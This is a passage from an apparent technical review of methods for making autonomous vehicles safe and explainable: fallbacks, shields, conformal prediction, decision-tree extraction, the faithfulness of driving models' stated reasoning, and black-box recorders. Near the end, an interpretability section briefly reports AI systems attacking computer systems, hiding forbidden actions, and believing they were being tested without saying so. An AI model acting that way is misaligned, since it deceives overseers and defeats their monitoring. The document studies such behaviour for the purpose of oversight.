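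If the measurements and the model are correct and the system switches to the fallback in time, the vehicle stays safe even if the complex controller outputs the worst possible command at every moment, so nobody has to verify the neural network. It is hard to find a fallback that is always safe. A delivery vehicle approaching a crossing can stop, but on a motorway a sudden stop may cause a collision from behind, and an aircraft cannot stop in the air.

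The two controllers can also fail together if they share a sensor or a piece of software. *GURU* reports that the nuclear industry's main concern about joint failures is a software fault that affects every identical copy, and that the industry guards against this by using different designs. In the vehicle, the fallback might rely on radar while the main controller relies on the camera.

### Shields for controllers that learn by trial and error

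In *reinforcement learning*, a program develops a controller by trying out actions and receiving numerical rewards. Its early actions may be very bad, which is harmless in a simulator but dangerous on a street. Both during and after training, a *shield* can check each action the controller proposes and replace any that could lead to a violation.

The barrier condition can serve as a shield. At a distance of 10 m and a speed of 8 m/s, with no delay, it would raise a proposed braking rate of 1 m/s² to 3 m/s² and leave a proposed rate of 3.5 m/s² unchanged. It corrects individual actions instead of handing control to another controller, as the Simplex design does. The emergency braking system of Vin and colleagues contains a shield that brakes fully whenever the measured distance is too short, and they proved in Lean that it does so whatever the ordinary throttle controller requests.

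A shield guarantees safety only if its model is correct and a safe action is available. If a pedestrian steps out 5 m in front of a vehicle travelling at 8 m/s, every possible action violates the rule, and the designer needs another way to choose among them, such as the ranked rules described earlier. A shield can also hide what the controller has failed to learn. If the reward does not penalise the shield's corrections, training does little to teach the controller to brake without them, and the vehicle may fail to brake if a developer later removes the shield.

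### Conformal prediction

A monitor also needs to detect when a network's output is unreliable. *Conformal prediction* does this by comparing a new case with past cases for which the right answer is known. Suppose a network estimates the distance to a pedestrian in 99 images that were not used in training and for which the true distance is known. If the 95th smallest error is 0.8 m, the error on a new image will be at most 0.8 m with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The vehicle can subtract 0.8 m from each estimate and brake accordingly. If the uncertainty is too large for safe driving, it can slow down or switch to the fallback.

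This guarantee requires no knowledge of how the network works, but the old and new images must be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. This is true if someone draws all of them at random from the same collection, but not if the 99 old images show dry streets and the new one shows fog. *GURU* likewise says that measures of uncertainty in general get worse when the data change, which is when an independent check matters most.

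Even when the assumption holds, the 95 per cent is an average over all conditions. If five-sixths of the images come from daytime and the network stays within 0.8 m in 99 per cent of them, it can fail in a quarter of the night images and still reach 95 per cent overall. The guarantee also applies to only one image at a time. Over 20 images, the 5 per cent chances of error could add up to 100 per cent, so there may be no guarantee that all 20 estimates are within 0.8 m. Successive images from a moving vehicle are not even exchangeable, because they resemble one another and each depends on the controller's earlier commands.

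### The DARPA underwater vehicle

The US defence research agency DARPA, through its Assured Autonomy programme, applied many of these methods to underwater vehicles that inspect pipes and cables. These vehicles must cope with currents, imprecise sonar and a lack of GPS. Farrell and colleagues present the work as a case that combines verification, runtime monitoring and a structured safety argument. Two detailed studies from Vanderbilt University, on different vehicles, show how much each part established.

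In *Case Study*, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2020) set out to prove that a vehicle 2 m long would avoid an obstacle. Its controller, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, receives the distance to the obstacle and the closest distance at which the vehicle would pass it. The network has only two hidden layers of 32 units each, but the rest of the system was too complicated to analyse. The researchers therefore kept the controller and replaced everything else. They used one small network in place of the sonar, another in place of a mathematical conversion step, and a linear model with eight state variables, fitted to simulator data, in place of the vehicle's equations of motion.

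They then calculated reachable sets, one second at a time, to show that the vehicle would stay at least 2 m from the centre of an obstacle.

| Starting situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Already on course to pass the obstacle | Safe; past the obstacle after 24 s |
| Heading for the middle of the obstacle | Safe; past the obstacle after 30 s |
| Heading for the obstacle from less than 17 m | Inconclusive after 11 s |
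| Far enough away for a small change of course | Safe; past the obstacle after 29 s and never within 12 m |

In the inconclusive case, the reachable set overlapped the forbidden area. This may mean that the vehicle could come too close, or only that the set was too large. The researchers say they allowed each state variable to vary by 0.0001 in either direction, but the printed range for one variable in this case lacks a minus sign, which makes it about 440 times wider than intended. This error could also explain the overlap if the calculation used the printed range.

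Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suggest that their four cases extend to any situation with the same two distances, because the controller uses no other inputs. The controller would give the same command, but the vehicle's response also depends on its current speed and rate of turn.

The linear model is the weakest part of the argument. In a test run, its predicted position differed from the simulator's by about 0.6 m on average. The researchers consider this small for a vehicle of that size, but it is nearly a third of the 2 m safety distance. To extend the proof to the simulator, they would have to enlarge every reachable set by the largest possible error, which cannot be determined from an average. Even then, the proof might not hold at sea, because the simulator only approximates real conditions.

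*Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* (Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues, 2021) studies runtime protection for a simulated BlueROV2, a small vehicle with six thrusters. A neural network compares the commands sent to the thrusters with their actual speeds and reports which thruster is faulty and how badly. The vehicle reduces the power of the opposite thruster to restore balance if the fault is mild, and switches both thrusters off if it is severe. A monitor based on conformal prediction assesses whether each report is reliable enough to use.

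To calibrate the monitor, the researchers shuffled readings from 349 simulated missions and set aside a fifth of the readings. Readings taken a second apart on the same mission could therefore be split between the training and calibration data, so the calibration data resembled the training data more closely than a new mission would. The network was right 92.6 per cent of the time on the calibration data, but 84.05 per cent on new missions with sharper turns.

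The monitor calculates a *credibility*, which is high if the reading resembles past examples of the reported fault, and a *confidence*, which is high if it does not resemble any other fault. The researchers searched for the combination that worked best on test data and arrived at 0.9 × credibility − 0.3 × confidence, with a threshold of −0.1. Because confidence counts against a report, this rule can behave strangely. For example, with a credibility of 0.1, it accepts a report whose confidence is 0.3 and rejects one whose confidence is 0.98. The tuned rule also loses the guarantee of conformal prediction.

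Stojcsics and colleagues write that the monitor raises recall from 84.05 to 98.37 per cent, but their other figures suggest that these two percentages measure different things. Of every 10,000 reports, the network gets 8,405 right. If 98.37 per cent is the share of correct reports that the monitor accepts, it accepts 8,268 of them, along with 478 wrong ones, for a total of 8,746. This reading reproduces the published accuracy of 93.85 per cent. It also means that about 94.5 per cent of accepted reports are correct, compared with 84 per cent of all reports, which is a smaller improvement than the recall figures imply.

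When the monitor rejects a report, the system treats the vehicle as healthy and continues operating. This avoids needless adjustments, but it is the wrong response if the reading is unfamiliar because the fault is of a new kind.

In 60 simulated missions with a damaged thruster, the vehicle failed to finish 27 without the adjustments and six with them. All six failures involved severe damage to one of the rear thrusters. The researchers report that the average distance from the planned path fell from 5.75 to 1.63 m, but the first average includes failed missions and the second excludes them. With failures included, the second is 1.99 m, still a large improvement. Detecting the fault and adjusting took 2.42 s on average, but more than 8 s for one type of mild fault.

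The vehicle also has simpler protections. It surfaces if the battery runs low or a sensor fails, and circles if it loses the pipe for more than two minutes. If the sonar images look unlike the training data, it slows down and eventually stops using them to locate the pipe. Surfacing requires working vertical thrusters, so the system never weakens one vertical thruster to balance another, which could leave the vehicle stuck under water.

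All the missions took place in simulation, and Stojcsics and colleagues left tests on a real BlueROV2 for later. The results of the two studies also can't simply be combined, because the proof of obstacle avoidance assumes that the thrusters work normally. The monitor becomes useful when a thruster fails, but the linear model then no longer describes the vehicle, so the proof no longer applies.

### Controllers that keep learning

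If a controller keeps learning after approval, the old proofs may no longer apply after an update. Vin and colleagues note that even a small change to a learned component can invalidate the analysis of the entire system. Dividing the system into components helps, because developers then need to recheck only the ones that changed. Rechecking after every update is practical if the check takes minutes, but not if it takes eight hours and the controller changes every second.

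Another solution is a fixed shield, which could enforce the safety rule while the vehicle keeps learning to drive smoothly or save energy. The barrier condition at 10 m requires braking of at least 3 m/s², whichever version of the controller is running. This works less well for the pedestrian detector, because the shield depends on it. An update that improves detection at night may worsen detection of wheelchair users, and conformal prediction needs a new set of calibration errors each time the network changes.

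### Several controllers on one road

Controllers that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. Suppose a line of cars is following a vehicle that brakes at 2 m/s², and each car brakes 10 per cent harder than the one in front. The seventh car behind the leader brakes at 3.9 m/s². The eighth would need to brake at 4.3 m/s², which it cannot do if its limit is 4 m/s². A line is *string stable* if disturbances do not grow as they pass from one vehicle to the next.

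*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) extends learned Lyapunov functions to this problem. It gives each vehicle its own certificate and sets conditions under which the certificates together guarantee string stability. The method also distinguishes the true equations of motion from the approximate ones used in training, and requires a limit on how sharply each controller reacts to a change in its input. These conditions suit a convoy whose members all use approved controllers, but they cannot be imposed on everyone at a crossing, where the other participants include cyclists, children and vehicles from other manufacturers.

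### Does the model match the world?

Every guarantee in this section depends on a model of the world, and developers have to take measurements to check that the model is accurate, because mathematics alone cannot show this. If they test the brakes 3,000 times under random conditions and the delay never exceeds half a second, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the delay will exceed that limit less than once in 1,000 times. This applies only to the conditions they sampled, so tests done entirely in summer with new brake pads provide little evidence about worn pads in January.

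A modest error can make the vehicle unsafe. If a wet road reduces the maximum braking from 4 to 3 m/s², the vehicle needs 14.7 m to stop from 8 m/s instead of 12 m, including the half-second delay. A monitor could compare the vehicle's actual braking with the model and correct the value of b. But on the first wet day, a monitor that relies on braking alone can't detect the change until the vehicle brakes, and by then the vehicle may already be too close to the crossing to stop in time.

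## Can the reasons for a decision be shown to the people who need them?

Suppose the delivery vehicle drove over the crossing in front of a pedestrian, who jumped clear. An engineer has to find the fault, the company that runs the vehicle has to decide whether to keep it in service, and a court may have to decide who was careless. The pedestrian wants to know whether the vehicle detected her.

The IEEE 7001 standard handles these differences by setting separate requirements for five groups of people. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* explains that the requirements for each group have five levels, from minimally acceptable to stringent. The draft standard, described in *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), defines transparency as a transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of a decision and meaningful to the recipient.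 The table gives one of the draft's requirements for each group.

| Group | What they need | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Users | To understand what the system is doing and why | A "why did you just do that?" function (level 3) |
| Bystanders and the public | To recognise an autonomous system and know what it records | The system identifies itself as autonomous (level 1) |
| Safety certifiers | To examine how the maker checked the system | Documents on verification and validation (lowest level) |
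| Accident investigators | To reconstruct what led to an accident | A log that includes the reasons for high-level decisions (level 4) |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | To interpret the findings and judge the company's conduct | An ethical risk assessment (level 2) |

Level 0 means no transparency. For each higher level, an assessor checks whether the system demonstrably has the required feature. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so Winfield and colleagues warn that saying only "system x is compliant" would be misleading. They recommend using an ethical risk assessment to choose the level for each group.

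To reach level 3 for users, the delivery vehicle needs a function that staff can activate after the near miss and that answers in speech or text, perhaps "I continued because I detected nobody on the crossing". For investigators, a level 2 log records sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs with their times. Level 3 adds decisions such as "continue", and level 4 adds the reasons for them, such as "pedestrian score 0.43, below the threshold of 0.5". The pedestrian gets much less, because the levels that Winfield and colleagues describe for bystanders cover identification, warnings and data collection, but not the reasons for a particular decision.

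An assessor who activates the "why" function and reads a clear sentence has confirmed that the function exists, but not that the sentence gives the real reason for the decision. The standard's drafters also disagreed about whether systems should provide explanations as well as raw logs, because an explanation is the system's interpretation of events and can add errors.

Engineers can obtain the reasons for a decision in three ways. They can build a controller that people can read, make a readable copy of one that people cannot, or generate an explanation after the decision.

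### Controllers that people can read

A *decision tree* reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no tests, usually on one quantity at a time. Anyone can follow the path that led to a particular decision, and that path is the actual reason for it.

However, a decision tree can need many tests to express a simple relationship. When someone is on the crossing, a vehicle travelling at speed v must brake before its distance from the crossing falls below vτ + v²/(2b), where τ is the delay before braking and b is the deceleration. A tree that tests speed and distance separately can only approximate this curve in steps. With a half-second delay and deceleration of 4 m/s², a tree with four speed bands, each 2 m/s wide, needs braking distances of 1.5, 4, 7.5 and 12 m to be safe at every speed in each band. At 6.1 m/s, the vehicle brakes 12 m from the crossing, although 7.7 m would be enough. With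 eight bands, it brakes at 9.6 m, but a reader has twice as many bands to check.

A short program can contain the formula itself, which is exact and easier to read. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Abhinav Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) used a computer search to find such programs for driving a simulated racing car. The programs steered more smoothly than a neural network trained for the same task and transferred more easily to tracks not used in training.

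Rational agents, whose ethical choices Dennis and colleagues verified, give reasons in terms closer to ordinary speech. Such an agent might brake because it believes a person is on the crossing, has the goal of not hitting anyone, and has a plan to achieve that goal by braking. A "why" function can report these beliefs, goals and plans, and the answer is faithful because the program used them to choose its action. Farrell and colleagues describe a household robot, the Care-O-bot, whose behaviours are groups of high-level rules. Users can create new behaviours, and researchers have used model checking on the robot's decisions.

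The agent's account ends where perception begins, because none of its rules explains why the detector gave the pedestrian a score of 0.43.

### Copying a network into a tree

If a neural network already controls a system well, engineers can train a decision tree to imitate it. Fitting the tree to a record of what the network does in many situations often fails. The tree makes small mistakes, which lead it into situations that are missing from the record because the network never entered them.

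*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which deals with this problem by letting the tree make its mistakes during training.

1. Run the network and record each state together with the action the network chose.
2. Give each recorded state a weight that reflects how much the choice of action matters there.
3. Draw a training sample in which states appear in proportion to their weights, and fit a tree to it.
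4. Run the tree, record the states it reaches, and label each with the action the network would have taken.
5. Add these to the record and return to step 2. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

The weight in step 2 comes from the *Q-function*, an estimate of the total future reward if the system takes a given action now and follows the network afterwards. The weight is the difference between the best and the worst action:

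weight(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over all actions a.

Suppose the vehicle is approaching an empty crossing, where continuing is worth 10 and braking 9.5. The weight is the difference, 0.5. With a pedestrian 12 m ahead, braking is worth 9 and continuing −100, so the weight is 109 and this state appears 218 times as often in the training sample as the empty crossing.

Bastani and colleagues obtained trees that performed as well as the original networks on three small tasks: two versions of the video game Pong, and balancing a pole on a moving cart. They then proved properties of the trees that would have been much harder to prove for the networks, including that one tree never loses at Pong and that another keeps the pole stable. The trees received quantities such as the positions of the ball and paddle, not the screen image.

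Later methods have removed some of VIPER's limitations. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, extended VIPER to several controllers that act together. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, found that imitation itself lowers performance when the tree has to be small, because a small tree cannot represent everything a complicated network does and may use up its few tests on behaviour it cannot fully reproduce. Their method instead calculates the tree of a given size that earns the highest reward, but it needs a complete model of the task. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, trained a tree by trial and error, with no network to copy.

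If a decision tree replaces the network as the controller, its rules are the actual reasons for each decision. If the network still controls the vehicle and the tree only explains it, the explanation is wrong wherever the two disagree, and a high rate of agreement can hide this. Suppose an engineer compares them in 10,000 recorded states, and in 100 of these the vehicle needs to brake because someone could be hurt. If the network brakes in only those 100 states, a tree that always outputs "continue" agrees with it 99 per cent of the time but is wrong every time the vehicle needs to brake.

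VIPER's weighting reduces this problem. With the weights above, the 100 critical states would make up about 69 per cent of the training sample instead of 1 per cent. But the weights come from the network's estimates. If they assign no danger to a pushchair, states with pushchairs get low weights, and the tree may be least accurate in the situation an investigator later asks about.

### Do readable models perform worse?

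In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) used the possibility of such disagreement to argue against explaining opaque models at all. She reasons that an explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original, and that a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also rejects the belief that readable models are necessarily less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful quantities, many models usually fit them about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. In one of her examples, a list of three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system used in American courts.

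Critics dispute both parts of the argument. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that a tree with thousands of branches may be harder to follow than a compact neural network, so a model is not readable just because its type is considered readable. Others object that the argument does not carry over to images, where a single pixel means nothing. Rudin's group addresses this with a network that classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. However, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that the parts such a network treats as similar need not look similar to a person.

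Experiments on control tasks mostly support Rudin's view where the inputs are already meaningful. Vos and Verwer's trees often came close to the best possible result with a depth of three, or at most seven tests in the whole tree. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) found that more readable controllers sometimes performed better than less readable ones, but that no single kind of readable controller gave the best compromise on every task.

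The delivery vehicle's braking rule can stay readable with no loss of performance, though none of this provides a readable pedestrian detector. A developer who uses one large network for both detection and braking gives up a readable braking rule for little or no gain in performance.

### Explanations produced afterwards

For the detector, engineers usually rely on explanations generated after the decision. A *saliency map* colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Many methods calculate it from the effect of a small change in each pixel. Such a map can mislead even for the two-ReLU braking network from section 3, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). At x = 1.5 the output is 1 and stays at 1 if x changes slightly, so the map would mark x as irrelevant, although x is the network's only input.

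In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a network's decision. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change completely. Some popular methods produced maps that hardly changed, because they mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture.

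People can still draw wrong conclusions from maps that pass this check. In the video game Breakout, a player can break a tunnel through a wall of bricks and send the ball behind it. Observers had taken bright areas around the tunnel as a sign that a trained network had learned to aim for it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, moved the tunnel and found that the bright areas did not consistently move with it.

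A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. Engineers find it by running the real network on an altered input, so it is true of that network. But several changes, such as a lighter coat or a higher sun, might each have raised the pedestrian's score above 0.5, and a company could report only the one that suits it. Deciding which change matters for blame requires a wider causal account of the accident.

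### Vehicles that write down their reasons

Some recent driving systems give reasons for their decisions in words. A *vision-language-action model* receives camera images, writes one or more sentences of reasoning, and produces a *trajectory*, the path the vehicle is to follow over the next few seconds. At a crossing, it might write that it will slow down because a pedestrian is stepping out. This text seems to provide both the level 3 function for users and the level 4 log for investigators.

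The explanation a system writes for its trajectory may have little to do with how it chose that trajectory. According to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), some systems produce the text and the trajectory from the same visual features, without making the trajectory depend on the text. Even when the trajectory can depend on the text, going directly from image to trajectory is easier to learn, so the trained model may not use its text.

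Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether the models' stated reasoning affects their driving. They rewrote the reasoning, left the images unchanged, and measured how far the trajectory moved. For example, they might replace "stop to yield to the pedestrian" with a statement that the path is clear. Since a model may react to any change of wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. For comparison, they also measured how far the trajectory moved when the cameras showed nothing.

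*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber, 2026) reports similar tests in a driving simulator. The researchers inserted a reason for braking that the model ORION had itself written, and ORION planned to travel 0.44 m less over the next three seconds. The reduction was 0.43 m when they shuffled the words into nonsense and 0.85 m when they replaced the whole text with repetitions of the word "depicts", so ORION was reacting to the text but not to its meaning.

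| Model | Do words and action agree? | Does changing the meaning change the action? |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Left or right agrees in 187 of 202 scenes | Slightly: up to 0.20 m, against 2.37 m with blank cameras |
| ORION | Speed agrees in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the situation | Hardly: nonsense works as well as a real reason |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Left or right agrees in 71 of 155 scenes | Yes: 0.48 to 0.64 m, against 3.28 m with blank cameras |

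The models whose statements best match their driving are also those whose statements influence it least. The statements and the driving could be separate responses to the same image, just as a passenger who sees a red light can correctly say why the car stopped without having stopped it. An auditor who only compared statements with driving would have ranked ORION above Alpamayo-1.5.

The figure of 71 out of 155 needs some caution because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by which side the trajectory ended on, and Alpamayo-1.5 often describes a small "nudge" around an obstacle. A vehicle can move left around a parked truck, as the model described, and still end up on the right because it then moved back or followed a bend to the right.

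The two teams also describe Alpamayo-1.5 differently. Nguyen and colleagues call its reasoning strongly causal, because inserting text about a car ahead on an empty road left the vehicle 20 m behind its normal position after six seconds. They treat the size of this effect as an upper limit, since their simulator looked unlike the model's training images, which probably made it rely more on the text. Manalu and colleagues used real driving scenes and found a weaker link between reasoning and trajectory. Deleting the reasoning changed the trajectory by only 0.005 m more than paraphrasing it did. False reasoning can therefore mislead the model, but in an ordinary scene it plans much the same path without any reasoning. An investigator who reads its log sees reasoning that could have influenced the decision but did not necessarily produce it.

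Changing the images instead of the text gives similar results. Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model had named as its reason, along with shadows and reflections, since the red glow of an erased car's tail lights could still reveal it. In every scene, the new reasoning no longer mentioned the object, but the trajectory did not always match the manoeuvre that the reasoning described. Conversely, *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites work on a related model, Alpamayo-R1, in which small changes to the image altered the vehicle's actions but not its stated reason. Some of these changes led to collisions, which a log of stated reasons would not distinguish from the safe runs.

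A model can also reason well when answering questions but fail to apply that reasoning to its driving. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which things in a scene affected the vehicle and what would happen if they changed. In one example, the vehicle proceeds because the light is green, a pedestrian at the kerb would matter only if she stepped out, and a parked car does not matter. The best model answered 70.6 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with about 46 per cent for guessing, and four models did worse than chance. Across the models, the quality of these answers did not correlate with the accuracy of the trajectories.

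### Training and monitoring for consistency

Developers can try to make the words and actions agree. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking for agreement while the vehicle is driving, so that a monitor would detect if the text read "stop" but the trajectory continued over the crossing. It also describes a method by Wu and colleagues for robots that handle objects on a table. The robot generates several sequences of actions, simulates their outcomes, and carries out one whose outcome fits its written plan.

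Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, explain why agreement between a model's written reasoning and its action is necessary but not sufficient for the reasoning to be faithful. If the written steps produce the action, each must follow from the one before it: the scene description from the image, the justification from the description, the decision from the justification and the trajectory from the decision. A break anywhere shows that the account is unfaithful, but a model can write a perfect chain and still calculate the trajectory in another way.

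Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of an Alpamayo model on 200 scenes, before and after further training by trial and error. The trajectories often improved even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a separate model, Pinocchio, to score the links in the chain, and used its scores as a reward. This raised their measure of faithfulness by 4 and 18 per cent compared with two other training methods. Because that measure is based on consistency, a model could improve on it by learning to write better justifications for what it was going to do anyway. More encouragingly, on artificial images of rare situations, the trained model responded 1.6 times as much as a leading model to changes in the scene, which better justifications alone would not explain.

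### Looking inside the network

If a network's words are unreliable, its internal calculations might be more informative. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out what a trained network's units and connections do. Early work found units that responded to seemingly unrelated things, such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks use the same units to represent unrelated concepts, and trained additional networks to separate the concepts.

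The largest teams have since reduced their ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda pointed to Anthropic's work on whether the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested, where a simple comparison of internal activity was useful and full reverse-engineering was not needed.

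Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. The team used to aim at a full understanding of networks' mechanisms, and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, so investigators need to find out what drove those decisions. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating internal activity into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

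*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such translator. *Activations* are the numbers a network's units produce while it processes an input. One language model turns a set of activations into a description, and another tries to recover the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate recovery, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

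The description may be false in places, because the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness or penalize a false phrase that leaves the recovery intact. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings by other methods. When they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. In the delivery vehicle, a similar tool might show whether the detector had registered a human shape before giving it a score of 0.43. Neither the score nor a saliency map can show this.

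Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, disputes the view that full understanding is out of reach, arguing that the field misread its early evidence. In InceptionV1, an old image network, almost none of the units in the last layer made sense. With ordinary improvements to the design, and the same size and training data, he finds 99 to 100 per cent of them easy to interpret. He presents this as a working hypothesis and extends it to very large language models. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, finds the work convincing on the whole but notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether it applies to models whose designs are secret. Even with a label for every unit, investigators would still have to work out how thousands of them combined to produce a single decision.

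### Do explanations help people catch errors?

A faithful explanation is useful only if it helps people make better decisions. Winfield and colleagues list over-confidence among the open problems with their standard, citing a study in which tools for explaining a model led people to trust it too much.

Larger experiments have also found that showing people how a model works can make them worse at noticing its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some participants could see how the model calculated its prediction, an explanation that was completely faithful because it was the model itself. Those who saw a simple calculation were better at predicting what the model would do than those who saw none. But they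 were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, apparently because the extra detail distracted them.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people an AI adviser about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

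Average accuracy can hide the harm done by explanations that make reviewers more likely to accept an account whether or not it is right. Suppose an autonomous vehicle's account of an incident is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a reviewer accepts 80 per cent of the accounts, right or wrong. The reviewer accepts 72 correct accounts and rejects two of the ten wrong ones, for a total of 74 correct judgements. If fluent explanations raise acceptance to 95 per cent, the total rises to 86, but the number of wrong accounts the reviewer catches falls from four to one in every 200 incidents.

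Explanations can also help people reject an AI's mistakes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people to solve mazes with an AI's suggestions. When a maze was hard and the explanation made it much easier to check the suggested route, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The explanation made little difference when checking it took as much effort as solving the maze.

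Someone reviewing the near miss who is told "no pedestrian detected" still has to search the video to check it. A picture with a box around everything the detector identified as a person takes a second to check, because the reviewer can see the woman in the dark coat standing on the crossing with no box around her.

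## What must be recorded so that a decision can be checked later?

A reviewer can look for the woman in the dark coat only if the vehicle kept the pictures. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposes that robots and autonomous systems carry an ethical black box, equivalent to the aircraft flight recorder mentioned in section 1. A later UWE Bristol post, *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, adds that the law should require such a device in all robots.

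### The ethical black box

Pepper is a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) lists what a black box for it would store: samples of images and sound, commands to the motors, the positions the joints reached, speech and screen output, battery level, network status and location. The black box should also store high-level decisions and, for spoken commands, both the raw audio and the text that the speech recogniser produced. By comparing the audio with the text, an investigator can tell whether the robot misheard a command or heard it correctly and acted badly.

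Such a recorder has limited space and overwrites its oldest data. According to Winfield and colleagues, a flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours, but a car's event recorder may hold as little as 30 seconds. If the pedestrian complains the next morning, a 30-second recorder that has kept running will already have overwritten any data about her.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a draft standard for the data a robot should record. It has fields for the robot's decision and the reason for it, and separate fields for what a motor was told to do and what it did. But almost all the fields are optional, and a record of the robot's operation needs to contain only its size, times and a checksum, a short number calculated from the record to detect errors. The draft suggests recording motors and short-range sensors every 2 seconds and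 camera images every 10 seconds. These intervals may suit a slow indoor robot, but the delivery vehicle travels 16 m in 2 seconds and 80 m in 10, so it could approach and pass the crossing between two images.

Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) describes prototypes that the researchers built for small robots. They then staged accidents to see whether the data helped. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers acted out two incidents in a warehouse. In the first, a worker wearing a powered exoskeleton scuffled with a colleague, who fell. In the second, the exoskeleton stopped working while the worker was lifting a box, and the box hit his face. Two investigators who did not know the script interviewed the participants and read the log, which held 12 values per second.

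They explained the second accident with high confidence because every value had dropped to zero, which they took as proof of a power failure. They were right: the organisers had disconnected the power. But a broken link between the exoskeleton and the laptop that stored the data might leave the same zeros, if the laptop filled gaps with zeros. A separate signal showing that the recorder was still receiving data would rule this out.

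The investigators could not determine whether the worker had pushed his colleague. The log showed no arm movement at the time, but a fault had prevented the box from storing the muscle sensor readings. Even if the box had stored them, sampling once per second could have missed a quick shove.

Webb, Jirotka and colleagues stress in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots* that a black box improves safety only as part of an investigation that also draws on witnesses and experts. One reason is that a log contains only what the robot detected. In a fictional case that Winfield and colleagues work through, a woman falls at home and her care robot raises no alarm. The log doesn't include the fall because the robot never detected it, but it does include a lost network connection and faulty sensor data, which explain why the robot missed the fall.

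### When is a log sufficient?

Suppose the delivery vehicle records its distance from the crossing, its speed and its brake command, and it drives through without braking. The detector may have missed the pedestrian, or it may have found her and the planner continued on purpose because a lorry was too close behind for the vehicle to stop safely. The log, shown in the first four columns below, is identical in both cases.

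| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Brake command | Score if the detector missed her | Score if the planner chose to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.96 |

An investigator cannot tell the two cases apart from the four columns alone, however often the vehicle records them. The investigator can do so if the vehicle also records the detector's score and the investigator knows that the threshold for braking was 0.5.

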